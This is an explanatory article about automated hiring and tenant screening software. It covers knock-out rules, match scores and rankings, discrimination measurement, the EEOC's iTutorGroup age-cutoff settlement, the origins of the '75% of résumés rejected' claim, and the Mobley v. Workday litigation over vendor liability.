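# Résumé and tenant screening software that rejects people before a human looks

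## How screening software decides whom a person sees

Screening software filters, scores or ranks applicants for a job or a home before a person reads their files, or instead of a person reading them. Employers and landlords buy it from a vendor and choose among the settings the vendor offers. The simplest products check a form against a list of conditions. More elaborate ones estimate how well a résumé fits a job posting, or how reliably a tenant will pay the rent. Only some of these products use artificial intelligence. A rule that rejects every applicant without a driving licence, for example, does not require it.

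The software saves a great deal of labour, but it also turns many people down for a job or a flat before anyone has read their application. Vendors and their customers often answer that the employer or landlord always makes the decision. Whether that is true depends on what happens to an application between submission and rejection.

### A job application

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, breaks a typical application into five steps in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). The applicant submits a CV or answers a chatbot's questions. The employer's system searches the application for certain words, skills or qualifications. It may then score, rank or filter the application. High scorers may go forward to an interview with the hiring manager. Those who score below a set threshold may be rejected before a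 recruiter can review their application.

Real processes often have more stages than this. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for its report *Recruitment rewired*. The chapter *Key findings* describes software that scores written answers, games, psychometric tests and interview transcripts, mostly before the applicant has dealt with a person. One company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places. It gives a personality assessment to everyone who meets the basic requirements, and thinks this is fairer to people with little experience to show. Employers also told the ICO that automation shortened hiring and improved retention.

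A person can intervene at several points. Before anyone applies, a recruiter sets the weights, deciding for example that adaptability should count for more than resourcefulness. After the software scores applicants, a hiring manager can open a dashboard and read the answers behind the scores. After a rejection, an applicant in the UK whose case no real person considered can contest the result and ask for a human review. The hiring manager's review matters most, because it happens while the outcome is still open and does not depend on the applicant knowing what happened. Employers generally said that managers reviewed the scores and chose candidates by hand, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, another chapter of the report, found that managers were often unlikely to look at the scores or answers of applicants near the bottom.

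### A rental application

Landlords have checked applicants' histories for decades, and in the United States they now mostly buy the checks from specialist companies. The applicant fills in a form and usually pays for the report, which the landlord or leasing agent orders. The screening company's software then gathers records of credit, evictions, criminal cases, income and past tenancies. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, reports in *Rental Housing* (2025) that some tools also use machine learning on past data to predict how reliable a renter will be. The landlord may see that prediction as a score or a recommendation before accepting or refusing the applicant.

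Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a tenant screening report is a consumer report, which is a third party's report on a person used for credit, jobs, housing and similar purposes. A landlord who rejects someone because of the report must disclose this in an adverse action notice. The notice comes after the rejection, so a correction may come too late for the applicant to get that flat. All three screening companies GAO interviewed said they correct errors that a renter or owner reports, and one lets renters check their records and add comments before they apply.

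The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, received roughly 26,700 complaints about tenant screening between January 2019 and September 2022, and about 17,200 of them concerned inaccurate information. These complaints cannot be used to estimate the error rate for all reports, because people whose reports are correct seldom complain. But they show why it matters whether a landlord can look at the records behind a score.

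### Four ways the software settles the outcome

A knock-out rule is a fixed condition that rejects anyone who fails it. The employers in the ICO's review began with yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant had the right to work in the UK or held a required qualification. The customer typically chooses the condition, and the software applies it to everybody. The ICO does not regard the outcome as a "decision" under data protection law, because it considers that the software merely enforces a static rule and does not evaluate the candidate. This legal distinction makes little difference to applicants. Nobody opens a file that fails, so a box ticked by mistake or a badly chosen condition ends the application as surely as a low score would.

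Screening software can give each applicant a match score, a number for how well they fit the posting, and reject anyone below a cutoff. If the cutoff is 70, applicants with 69 and 12 receive the same rejection email. The vendor's engineers decide how to score a résumé and the employer sets the cutoff, but none of them looks at the applicant. Match scores come up in Derek Mobley's lawsuit against the vendor Workday over a long run of rejections. A cutoff can also develop informally. The ICO describes a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green and gives the manager everyone's answers. The manager is trained to review all of them, but in practice reads the greens and some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The regulator classes those red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

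Software that ranks applicants can keep a recruiter from seeing most of them without formally rejecting anyone. Suppose 500 people apply for one job and the software puts them in order. The recruiter starts at the top and stops after opening 25 profiles, having found enough good candidates. The other 475 get a form letter once the employer fills the job, or they hear nothing. At two minutes a file, reading all 500 would have taken nearly 17 hours, against 50 minutes for the 25, so most applicants would have gone unread under almost any system. The ranking determined which ones, and a different 475 would have lost out if the recruiter had read in order of arrival. The scores of the 25th and 26th applicants may have differed by only a fraction of a point, a gap the recruiter would have ignored with both files open.

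In the last case, the report comes back as "decline" without the reasons. Advocacy groups told GAO that screening algorithms may give landlords a recommendation without disclosing the data behind it or how the data were weighted. The National Consumer Law Center's *Digital Denials* reports that in some cases landlords receive only the score or recommendation. Such a landlord may be free to overrule the report but can't tell whether an offence was trivial or grave, or whether the record even belongs to the applicant. In the dispute over CrimSAFE, a product that screens criminal records, the leasing office could not see what the rejection was based on. Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, points to research and litigation suggesting that housing providers tend to defer to the report's conclusion.

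### When an output is the decision

In all of these cases, the software's output was effectively the decision if a different output would have changed the result and nobody with the power to change the result saw the file. This is true even if the output is called something else in the contract or the rejection letter.

If software ranks an applicant 300th out of 500 and no one reads her application, but a recruiter would have read it had she ranked 10th, the ranking was an effective decision about her. It was not an effective decision about the candidate ranked 4th, whose application the recruiter read and whom the recruiter interviewed and turned down. Because the same ranking can decide the result for one applicant and not for another, the test has to be applied to each applicant, not to the product as a whole. "Result" here means the outcome of the screening stage, since nobody can know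 whether the applicant ranked 300th would have got the job.

"Seeing the file" also needs a strict definition. A landlord who reads the word "decline" has seen the output and not the applicant's records, and a manager who glances at a red label has seen little more. The ICO's legal test is similar, and depends on whether a human can really influence the decision before it takes effect and "has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it". The regulator adds that the people who design and configure a scoring model do not count as that human, because their work comes long before any decision about a particular person.

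The test is hard to apply from outside. An applicant sees a rejection and perhaps the time it arrived, but only the employer's or vendor's logs would show whether anyone opened the profile. Applicants also cannot count on being told. Many of the employers the ICO spoke to did not think they were making automated decisions, so their privacy notices did not fully inform candidates about them.

### How common the software is

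The ICO concluded that many employers using automated recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions. It drew its evidence from volunteers and stresses that this was not an audit, so the findings can't be used to estimate the percentage of employers that do this. The most useful US figure comes from 2026 research by SHRM, the professional body for human resources staff, which found that 27% of organizations use AI in recruiting. Résumé screening and matching were among the most common uses. The survey drew on more than 1,900 HR professionals (House, 2026, *The Real Impact of AI in HR*). AI adoption reached 60% among organizations with 5,000 or more employees and was much lower among smaller ones. Large employers also attract many applicants, so the share of applications screened by such software is probably higher than the share of employers that use it.

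Surveys by companies that sell services to jobseekers give much larger numbers. In a 2026 survey by Resume Genius of 1,500 US hiring managers and hiring team members, 87% used AI somewhere in recruitment and 58% used it to screen résumés. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports another of the company's 2026 surveys, in which 35% of 1,000 hiring managers used AI to screen or rank applications. The 23-point gap between two surveys from one vendor suggests that wording and sampling strongly affect the results. SHRM's figure also describes organizations, whereas these surveys count individuals, and a hiring manager who pastes a few résumés into a chatbot may well answer yes to a question about AI. All these surveys, including SHRM's, miss simple knock-out rules, which involve no AI.

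Figures on rejection without review are even weaker. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking firm, in which 37% automated rejections entirely. In another survey, covered by the trade publication HR Dive, only 26% required human oversight of every rejection. These surveys can't establish a rate, but both suggest that rejection without human review is not rare.

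Shelterforce (2025), citing the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, reported that a majority of landlords use some form of screening technology. It added that the share may be as high as 90%. The advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 400 landlords and more than 1,000 renters in California. Its original report, TechEquity (2024), says that almost two-thirds of the landlords received reports containing an AI-generated score or recommendation. TechEquity (2025) gives the figure as 57.5%, which is safer to use. Only 16% of the landlords said they received predictive information. Smaller landlords and those with lower-income tenants used AI-enabled screening most. Just 3% of renters could name the company that had assessed them.

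### Applications written by machine

The 500 applicants in the example are a plausible number. Recruiters handle about 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021, according to data from the recruiting firm Ashby in Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026). An average posting on the hiring platform Greenhouse draws around 254 applicants (Fortune, 2026). These figures come from vendors, but they are based on counts of applications rather than opinion polls.

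Applicants' own use of AI explains part of the rise in applications. Greenhouse's chief executive told Fortune that jobseekers can buy a tool for about $20 that applies to jobs automatically. By June 2025 LinkedIn was receiving 11,000 applications a minute, up more than 45% in a year. The Star's *AI sludge has entered the job search* (2025) described candidates using ChatGPT to put every keyword from a job description into a résumé, which makes the simplest screening software less effective because it looks for those keywords.

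Large language models have also weakened one of the signals that human readers relied on. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how closely applications on the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com fitted the job posting. Employers would pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications before large language models arrived, but not afterwards. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied what happened when the same marketplace gave some workers an AI tool for cover letters. Letters became more tailored, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers turned to work histories instead. Both studies cover freelance work on a single platform, not salaried jobs, but the mechanism is general. A good letter used to take effort, so employers could learn something about the applicant from it. Now that it takes little, employers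 have more applications to read and less reason to read them, and their heavier reliance on work history puts newcomers and people with gaps in employment at a disadvantage.

### Measuring discrimination

Most of the legal disputes over screening software concern discrimination, for which US law has two theories. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or age, as when a knock-out rule rejects everyone over 50. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. It can be unlawful even without proof of intent, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. For example, if a rule that rejects anyone with a two-year gap in employment excludes far more women than men, the employer may have to show that the job requires it. In housing, advocates told GAO that software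 that recommends refusing anyone with a criminal or eviction record may most affect Black and Hispanic renters, who are overrepresented in those records.

The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In the earlier example of 500 applicants, 300 are men and 200 are women. The recruiter opened the profiles of 25 applicants, 18 men and 7 women.

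| | Applicants | Opened | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 300 | 18 | 6.0% |
| Women | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |

The impact ratio for women is 3.5 ÷ 6.0, or about 0.58. Under the four-fifths rule, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) sets out, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, and it is less reliable with small numbers. If the recruiter had opened 16 men's profiles and 9 women's, the ratio would have been 0.84 and the same software would have passed. The employer hires only one person, which is too few to give a useful rate, so a disparity in whose profiles are read shows up only if someone measures it at that stage.

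The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which may be rescinded. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the main such law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. The Justice Department argued that the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination by exposing them to liability for unequal outcomes regardless of likely intent. By October the EEOC had sent the White House its proposal to rescind the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

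Rescinding the Uniform Guidelines would remove the federal yardstick for disparate impact but not the liability for it, according to the law firm Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026). Allen and Timko's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* reports that California, New York, New Jersey and Illinois have written disparate impact into state law. The federal retreat still puts applicants at a practical disadvantage, because the EEOC has closed investigations that rested on disparate impact alone. An employer that writes an age limit into its application software can still be liable under a separate theory, disparate treatment.

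## iTutorGroup: an age cutoff written into the application software

iTutorGroup was the brand name of three linked companies that taught English online to students in China. They hired thousands of tutors in the United States each year to work from home. In May 2022 the EEOC sued them under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, the federal law that protects workers aged 40 and over. The EEOC (2022) alleged that in 2020 the companies had programmed their application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that it had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants.

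One of those applicants, Wendy Pincus, exposed the rule by applying twice. The first time, she gave her real birth date and the company immediately rejected her. About a day later she submitted the same information except for a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview, according to HR Dive's account of the complaint. She then took the matter to the EEOC.

### What iTutorGroup paid and changed

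iTutorGroup denied all the allegations. It also argued that its tutors were independent contractors, which would have put them outside the age discrimination law altogether. The two sides planned to investigate that question first and the rejected applications second, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*. They settled in August 2023, so no court ever ruled on the age limits.

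A judge signed the settlement on 8 September 2023 as a consent decree, which a court can enforce. Under the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Consent Decree* (2023), iTutorGroup admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay $365,000 to people it had allegedly rejected in March and April 2020 because of their age. Half was back pay and half was damages. Split equally among 200 people, that would have been $1,825 each before tax.

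The company may no longer screen tutors by age or sex, or ask for a birth date before it makes an offer, though it may ask whether someone is over 18. Most of its other duties begin only if it starts hiring American tutors again. It would then have to train its hiring staff, invite the rejected applicants to reapply, interview everyone who did, and explain to the EEOC in detail why any of them did not get an offer. iTutorGroup had already stopped hiring in the United States and told the court it had no plans to resume. The decree lasts until at least September 2028, and unless the company resumes hiring there in that time, the rejected applicants will get some money but not another chance at the job.

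### Why the case was easy to prove

This case was simpler than most disputes about screening software because the alleged rule named an age. The EEOC could treat it as disparate treatment without an impact ratio or any other statistics. The rule also treated men and women differently, since a 57-year-old woman would fail and a 57-year-old man would pass. The EEOC sued only over age, but the ban on screening by sex also covers this difference.

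Pincus changed only the birth date between her two applications, and the outcome changed. This test works less well on software that weighs many features of a résumé, because changing one field may shift the score without moving the applicant past the cutoff. Even in this case, the two applications could show only that the birth date mattered. Finding the exact age limits, or how many other people they had excluded, would take the software's settings or the company's records.

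It was also unusually clear who was responsible. By the EEOC's account, the companies that did the hiring had also programmed the rule, so the agency sued no outside vendor. "Even when technology automates the discrimination, the employer is still responsible," said Charlotte Burrows, who then chaired the agency. The first rejection came immediately, so it is very unlikely that anyone read the application before the software rejected it.

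The complaint described a form that asked for a birth date and software that compared the answer with a fixed limit, which a spreadsheet filter could also do. Seyfarth's *EEOC's Settlement Challenging Simple Algorithm Provides Warning for Employers Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that the complaint did not allege any use of artificial intelligence. Many reporters still treated the case as a landmark for the technology, and Claims Journal (2023) described hiring software "powered by artificial intelligence".

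Seyfarth also described a similar case about citizenship. In 2022 and 2023 the Justice Department settled with 30 employers over internship and job postings on a college recruiting platform run by Georgia Tech. The platform let employers limit postings to US citizens, and in many cases it then blocked other eligible students from applying. After a permanent resident complained about one such posting, investigators found dozens more. The employers paid more than $1.6 million in total penalties, although they did not operate the platform.

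### Rules that name no protected trait

Most knock-out rules reject people who have been out of work for too long, who lack a certain credential or whose résumés don't contain the right words. They don't mention age, sex or citizenship. To measure how common such rules were, Fuller, Raman and colleagues surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany in January and February 2020 for *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report by Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture. In May and June 2020, they also surveyed 8,720 workers. About half were out of work or wanted more hours, and the rest had been in that position before finding jobs.

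Of the employers surveyed, 63% used recruitment management software, and nearly all of those used it to filter or rank applicants at the start. Among employers that used it this way, 48% filtered out candidates for "middle-skills" jobs who had an employment gap of more than six months. These jobs usually need some training after school but not a four-year degree. People often repeat the 48% figure without its qualifications. Joseph Fuller himself said in the Harvard Gazette's *New study says hidden workers are being excluded* (2021) that half of all US companies had such a filter. But the 48% leaves out employers without the software, and the survey covered three countries. Multiplying the percentages gives roughly 28% of all the employers surveyed.

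A filter of this kind detects a gap in employment but not the reason for it. Fuller and colleagues mention difficult pregnancies, sick relatives and military spouses who have to move. Credential filters can also reject veterans who learned a skill in the forces but lack the civilian certificate. Keyword filters can reject veterans too, because they often describe their work in terms that employers don't search for.

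Among employers using the software, 88% said their hiring process screened out qualified candidates for high-skills jobs for not matching the exact criteria, and 94% said the same of middle-skills jobs. These totals include everyone who answered "sometimes", so they don't show how many good applicants a typical employer lost. Nearly half of the executives (47%) said that no more than half of their recent middle-skills hires had met every requirement in the posting. If those employers had turned every requirement into a knock-out rule, they would have rejected many of the people they hired. Part of the trouble is that postings accumulate requirements over time. For middle-skills jobs, 72% of employers reused the old posting with few changes or none.

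These findings are dated, since Fuller and colleagues questioned employers before the pandemic and almost three years before ChatGPT's release. Later surveys of AI in hiring can't show whether filters for employment gaps have since become rarer, and the ICO's interviews give no rate for any particular rule.

An employment-gap rule is also much harder to challenge than an age limit. An applicant could reapply, as Pincus did, with false dates that closed the gap. An interview offer would prove that the employer rejects people with gaps, which is not illegal in itself. She would still have to show disparate impact, and the federal government has retreated from such claims.

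### Why employers use them

The main reason is the volume of applications. According to Fuller and colleagues, an average posting drew almost 120 applicants in the early 2010s, and a corporate job drew about 250 by the end of the decade. Companies typically interviewed four to six applicants. Sullivan (2013), in *Why You Can't Get a Job … Recruiting Explained By the Numbers*, cited recruiters who said that more than half of the applicants for a typical job lacked its basic qualifications.

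Some requirements also leave the employer no choice. A hospital can't employ a nurse without a licence, so reading the rest of her application would only delay the rejection. And a fixed rule treats everyone alike, whereas one recruiter may forgive a gap in employment that another holds against the applicant.

Most applicants wouldn't get a careful reading even if employers dropped their filters. Sullivan cites a study by the job site TheLadders, which observed recruiters at work and found they spent an average of six seconds on a résumé, with about four of those seconds going to job titles, employers, dates and education. A recruiter working at that speed could easily reject someone for an employment gap without wondering what caused it.

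These arguments are convincing for a nursing licence, which a nurse must have to do the job, but much less so for a six-month gap, which is only a proxy for skill. Employers told Fuller and colleagues that people with recent experience were more likely to have better skills. That may be true on average, but a knock-out rule rejects every applicant with a gap, whatever else is on the résumé. Consistency makes this worse, because an applicant turned down by one recruiter might find a more sympathetic one, but the filter rejects them every time. Fuller and colleagues recommended that employers search for the skills a job needs instead of excluding people for what they lack. This would still let an employer cut 250 applications to a manageable number.

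### Does the software reject 75% of résumés?

Employers collect and manage applications in an applicant tracking system (ATS). According to a popular claim, these systems reject 75% of résumés before a human sees them. *Your job application was rejected by a human, not a computer* (2020) describes Christine Assaf's search for the source of this claim after she heard a speaker repeat it at a presentation.

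The earliest known version comes from Preptel, a now defunct company that sold jobseekers help with getting past the software. CIO's *Five insider secrets for beating applicant tracking systems*, from around 2012, cited Preptel for the claim that the systems "kill 75 percent of candidates' chances of landing an interview", but didn't explain how the figure was calculated. In a March 2012 press release carried by RecruitingDaily, *How to Beat the Automated Resume Screening System and Get Hired*, Preptel's founder put the average applicant's chance of a "hit" from a computer selection process at 4 to 5 percent.

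The original claim was about applicants who don't get interviews, which is normal. If 250 people apply and the employer interviews five, 98% miss out whether a person or a machine does the screening. Later versions changed the claim to one about software discarding résumés. *Resume Tips for Applicant Tracking Systems*, by the staffing firm Snelling, credits CIO with reporting that the systems discard approximately 75% of résumés. Sullivan's article may be a second source of the confusion. He wrote that of every 100 completed applications, 75 are screened out by "either the ATS or a recruiter", which becomes the myth if the recruiter is left out.

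The same CIO article described a better-documented problem. The research firm Bersin & Associates wrote an ideal résumé for a clinical scientist's job and submitted it to a leading applicant tracking system. The software lost one of the candidate's jobs because the date came before the employer's name, missed several degrees, and scored the résumé at only 43% for relevance. This serious error could easily have left a strong candidate's résumé unread, but the software ranked it low rather than rejecting it automatically.

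The most direct evidence against the 75% claim is thin. *Study reveals ATS rarely auto-rejects CVs, debunks 75% myth* (Williams, 2025) reports that Enhancv, which offers a résumé builder, interviewed 25 US recruiters in 2025. BetaNews' *Study debunks viral claim that AI filters out most job applicants* reports that 23 of them (92%) said their systems did not automatically reject résumés for their formatting or content. Twenty-five people can't represent all recruiters, and they were describing their own work. Their answers are also little help in judging knock-out questions on the application form, which can get someone rejected before the résumé matters.

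Those recruiters blamed volume and timing. Many pause or take down a posting once they have enough strong candidates, according to ClearanceJobs' *Recruiters Reveal ATS Doesn't Kill Your Resume, It's Overwhelming Volume* (2026). More than half said applying in the first two or three days greatly improved the chance of being seen. A late application may therefore go unread even though the software never judged it.

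By contrast, about 78% of the executives in *Hidden Workers* estimated that filtering eliminated at least half of the candidates for middle-skills jobs. They were guessing, and they may have known less about daily practice than recruiters do, but their answers make it hard to dismiss automatic rejection as a myth. The share of applicants rejected automatically probably varies a great deal between jobs. If a job requires a rare licence, one question could eliminate most applicants, while for another job the software might reject nobody.

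Some of the dispute is only about blame. *Applicant Tracking Systems Aren't Excluding Job Applicants—People Are*, published by the vendor HiringThing, blames the people who choose the criteria, while the job board College Recruiter (2026) blames the software that applies them. According to the EEOC's account, iTutorGroup's rejections required both people to set the age cutoff and software to apply it.

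## Workday: match scores, and whether the vendor answers for rejections

Unlike iTutorGroup, employers usually buy their screening software from a vendor, which then has some influence over who gets through. Derek Mobley sued one vendor, Workday, in federal court in California in February 2023. He says employers using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, but he did not sue any of those employers.

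Workday sells subscription software for personnel and finance departments, and two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are reportedly customers. A Workday witness testified that its recruiting product received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million job offers, according to Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), whose article *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* draws on a Reuters report. Those totals cover the whole platform, including employers that don't use the disputed features.

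No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. In almost four years the judges have decided only which claims may go ahead, who may join the case and what evidence each side must hand over.

### The three features and what a recruiter sees

Candidate Skills Match comes with Workday's recruiting product, and each employer can turn it on or off. It uses AI to identify the skills in the employer's posting and in the applicant's résumé or application form, then labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low" for the employer. An application can also be marked "pending" or "unable to score". Workday described the feature this way in written answers to Mobley's lawyers, which appear in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025).

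Suppose a hospital wants a stores manager with skills in inventory control, budgeting and staff scheduling. One applicant lists "inventory control". Another has done the same work but writes that she "kept twelve wards supplied". If the software finds the skill in the first phrase but misses it in the second, the second applicant may drop from "strong" to "fair". The hospital chose the three skills, but the vendor's software determines which phrases count as evidence of them and how many matches make an applicant "strong".

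Spotlight and Fetch came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. Spotlight measures how well an application matches a requisition, an employer's formal request to fill a job. Fetch starts from the open job and suggests people for it, including past applicants, according to Workday's filings and Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Someone Fetch does not suggest never receives a rejection, because she did not apply for that job and probably does not know it exists. Bias in Fetch would therefore be even harder for an applicant to notice than bias in a match score.

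Workday says its customers can "enable, disable, use, or ignore" all of these features. A label determines the outcome for any applicant whose file a recruiter leaves unopened because of it, even though the label does not reject anyone by itself.

Workday has also told the court that its AI cannot reject an applicant without some participation by the employer. But its website advertised that the product could save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Recruiters use "dispositioning" to mean recording the outcome of an application, which is often a rejection. Both statements could be true if an employer sets a rule once and the software applies it to everyone, but the employer's participation would then end before the applicant applied.

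### What Mobley alleges

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has depression and anxiety. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 positions at companies that use Workday to screen applicants, that he was qualified for them, and that every company rejected him. Some rejections arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his application, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* Four other people over 40 later told the court that they had sent hundreds of applications through Workday with almost no success. Each reported at least one automated rejection for a job whose requirements they met.

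A long run of rejections is weaker evidence than it sounds. If employers interview five of every 250 applicants, an average applicant has a 2% chance each time, and someone who applied for 100 such jobs would have about a 13% chance of getting no interviews. This assumes the outcomes are independent, but the same person sends much the same résumé each time, so whatever puts off one recruiter may put off the next, and long runs of rejections are more common than this estimate. An applicant who meets the requirements, however, should do better than average.

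The timing is better evidence, since a recruiter is unlikely to read and reject an application within an hour in the middle of the night. But an applicant can't tell from a quick rejection which part of the software caused it, because an employer's own knock-out rule could trigger the same email just as fast as a low match score.

Mobley also alleges that Workday's algorithms learn from an employer's current staff and therefore favour applicants who resemble those employees. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college in Atlanta, and the plaintiffs argue that this could have indicated his race. Software trained on a mostly white workforce might learn to mark down a college that few of those employees attended, even if it never received data on anyone's race.

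Workday disputes this. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare the qualifications in an application with those the employer asked for, and are "not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics". That is a good answer to a charge of disparate treatment, but only a partial answer to one of disparate impact, which concerns results. A tool that does not use age can still score older applicants lower, for example if they describe their skills in older terms. But Workday's description of Candidate Skills Match does create a difficulty for the plaintiffs, because if the software compares only skills, the name of a college should make no difference.

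The allegation about current staff mainly concerned another product, the Workday Assessment Connector. Workday's lawyers said in court that the connector only linked to other companies' AI, but offered no evidence at the time. It is not among the three features that Workday's latest filings list as challenged.

### July 2024: not an employment agency, but possibly an agent

US employment discrimination law applies to employers, employment agencies and a few other bodies, so Mobley had to show that it covered Workday, a software company. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it did not show this and did not adequately identify the practice that caused the harm. He filed again the following month, arguing that Workday was an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent.

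The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) allowed the disparate impact claims against Workday to continue on the theory that it was the employers' agent. Judge Lin dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated on purpose. She also dismissed for good the theory that Workday was an employment agency, which in the legal sense procures employees for employers, as a headhunter does. Workday had argued that it does not procure employees.

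An agent, in this context, is someone who does part of an employer's job on its behalf. If a company pays an outside recruiter to read applications and turn down the weak ones, the recruiter can be liable for how it does that work. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had delegated the same task to software. Judge Lin considered this enough to make Workday plausibly an agent, because the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, and so helped decide who got an interview.

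The judge refused to treat the software differently from a person doing the same job. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* quotes her as writing that a distinction between the two would "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". If the law made that distinction, an employer could replace a recruiter with a program, and the outside firm that did the screening would no longer be liable for it.

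Judge Lin also said that a vendor is an agent only if it contributes some judgement of its own. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refused to interview anyone above a cutoff, the spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because the software would only have carried out the employer's instructions. For the same reason, a vendor would not be liable for most knock-out rules, or for an age limit like the one alleged at iTutorGroup, even if the employer had typed it into the vendor's product.

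Candidate Skills Match is somewhere in between. The employer supplies the posting, and Workday can fairly say that the software looks for what the employer asked for. But Workday's software interprets the résumé and chooses the label. An outside recruiter would also work from the employer's job description, and that wouldn't make the recruiter a mere tool like a spreadsheet. The comparison favours Mobley, as long as employers actually rely on the labels to decide whom to consider.

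The law firm Seyfarth pointed out that most employers might not describe their use of screening software as delegating the rejection of candidates. Judge Lin decided only that Workday could be liable if employers had delegated that task. She did not decide whether they had, because at that point in the case she had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true.

The EEOC backed the agent theory in an April 2024 brief. It has since turned away from disparate impact, but Mobley is suing as a private individual and can continue without the agency's support.

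### May 2025: a "low" label can count

Mobley next asked to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join his age claim. The federal age discrimination law allows this through a collective action, in which people become plaintiffs only if they sign up. To get the judge's permission to send notices at this preliminary stage, Mobley needed only substantial allegations that the applicants were in a similar position, because the defendant could try to break up the collective later, once both sides had gathered evidence. In May 2025 Judge Lin ruled that he had made such allegations.

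Workday had argued that the collective had no members. Mobley wanted to include everyone whom Workday had "denied employment recommendations", but Workday said it did not recommend applicants, screen them out or predict how they would do in a job. Judge Lin found this hard to reconcile with Workday's website, which advertised AI-driven "job recommendations", and with its written answers, which described software that labelled applicants from "strong" to "low".

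She also rejected the argument's assumption that software takes part in a hiring decision only if it can reject someone by itself. Mobley claimed that the software participated in the decision, which is a broader claim than that it rejected applicants automatically. Even if Workday's AI could not reject anybody, giving an applicant a "low" label might count as denying them a recommendation.

An applicant must meet three conditions to belong to the collective. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application. The result must have been anything other than a recommendation to hire. And either the employer must have received that result or Workday must have rejected the applicant automatically. Applicants whom an employer screened out using only its own criteria don't belong, even if the employer used Workday to do it.

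Judge Lin did not decide which labels count as a recommendation. A "low" label plainly doesn't, but "fair" and even "good" are debatable, and she told the two sides to try to agree. The answer could greatly change the size of the group.

Workday also objected that the applicants differ too much to share a case. Some who had come forward lacked the minimum qualifications for some of the jobs, some had left signs of their age off their applications, and some had received interviews or offers through Workday. Judge Lin answered that the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, not losing a particular job. If a race official made every runner over 40 start ten metres back, all of them would have a complaint, including those who would have lost anyway and any who still won. Applicants may still have to show that they were qualified if they want money, but not if they only want the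 practice to stop.

Under this idea of harm, an older applicant given an unfairly "low" label could belong to Judge Lin's collective even if a recruiter read the file anyway and the label did not decide the outcome. This makes a group case possible, since the plaintiffs don't have to reconstruct what happened to each application, but it also includes many people who may not have lost anything because of the software.

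Workday warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software since September 2020 and that notices might reach hundreds of millions of people. Judge Lin replied that this estimate ignored the limits in the definition, and that the number of people a company may have harmed is no reason not to notify them of the case. The Clearinghouse reports that in July 2025 she added applicants scored by the HiredScore features, over Workday's objection that these were a separate product with different algorithms. In December 2025 she approved a plan for the notices. More than 15,000 people had joined by November 2026.

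### Which claims survived in 2026

The age claim also depended on a more basic question, whether job applicants can sue over disparate impact under the federal age law. Employees can, but the law's wording leaves room to argue that applicants cannot, and federal appeals courts in Atlanta and Chicago ruled that way in 2016 and 2019. If Judge Lin had agreed with them, the federal age claim and the collective built on it would have failed. In March 2026 she ruled that applicants can sue. Workday asked to appeal that ruling immediately to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, and she refused because an appeal in the middle of the case would not advance it, according to the July entry in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The Ninth Circuit could still disagree with her after a final judgment, and the parties would then have spent years on a claim that the law does not allow.

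In November 2025 Mobley asked to add three more named plaintiffs and claims of sex discrimination and violations of California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Judge Lin at first found that the plaintiffs had not tied the state claims to California. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that the plaintiffs rewrote those claims to allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there, and that she let them proceed on 22 June 2026.

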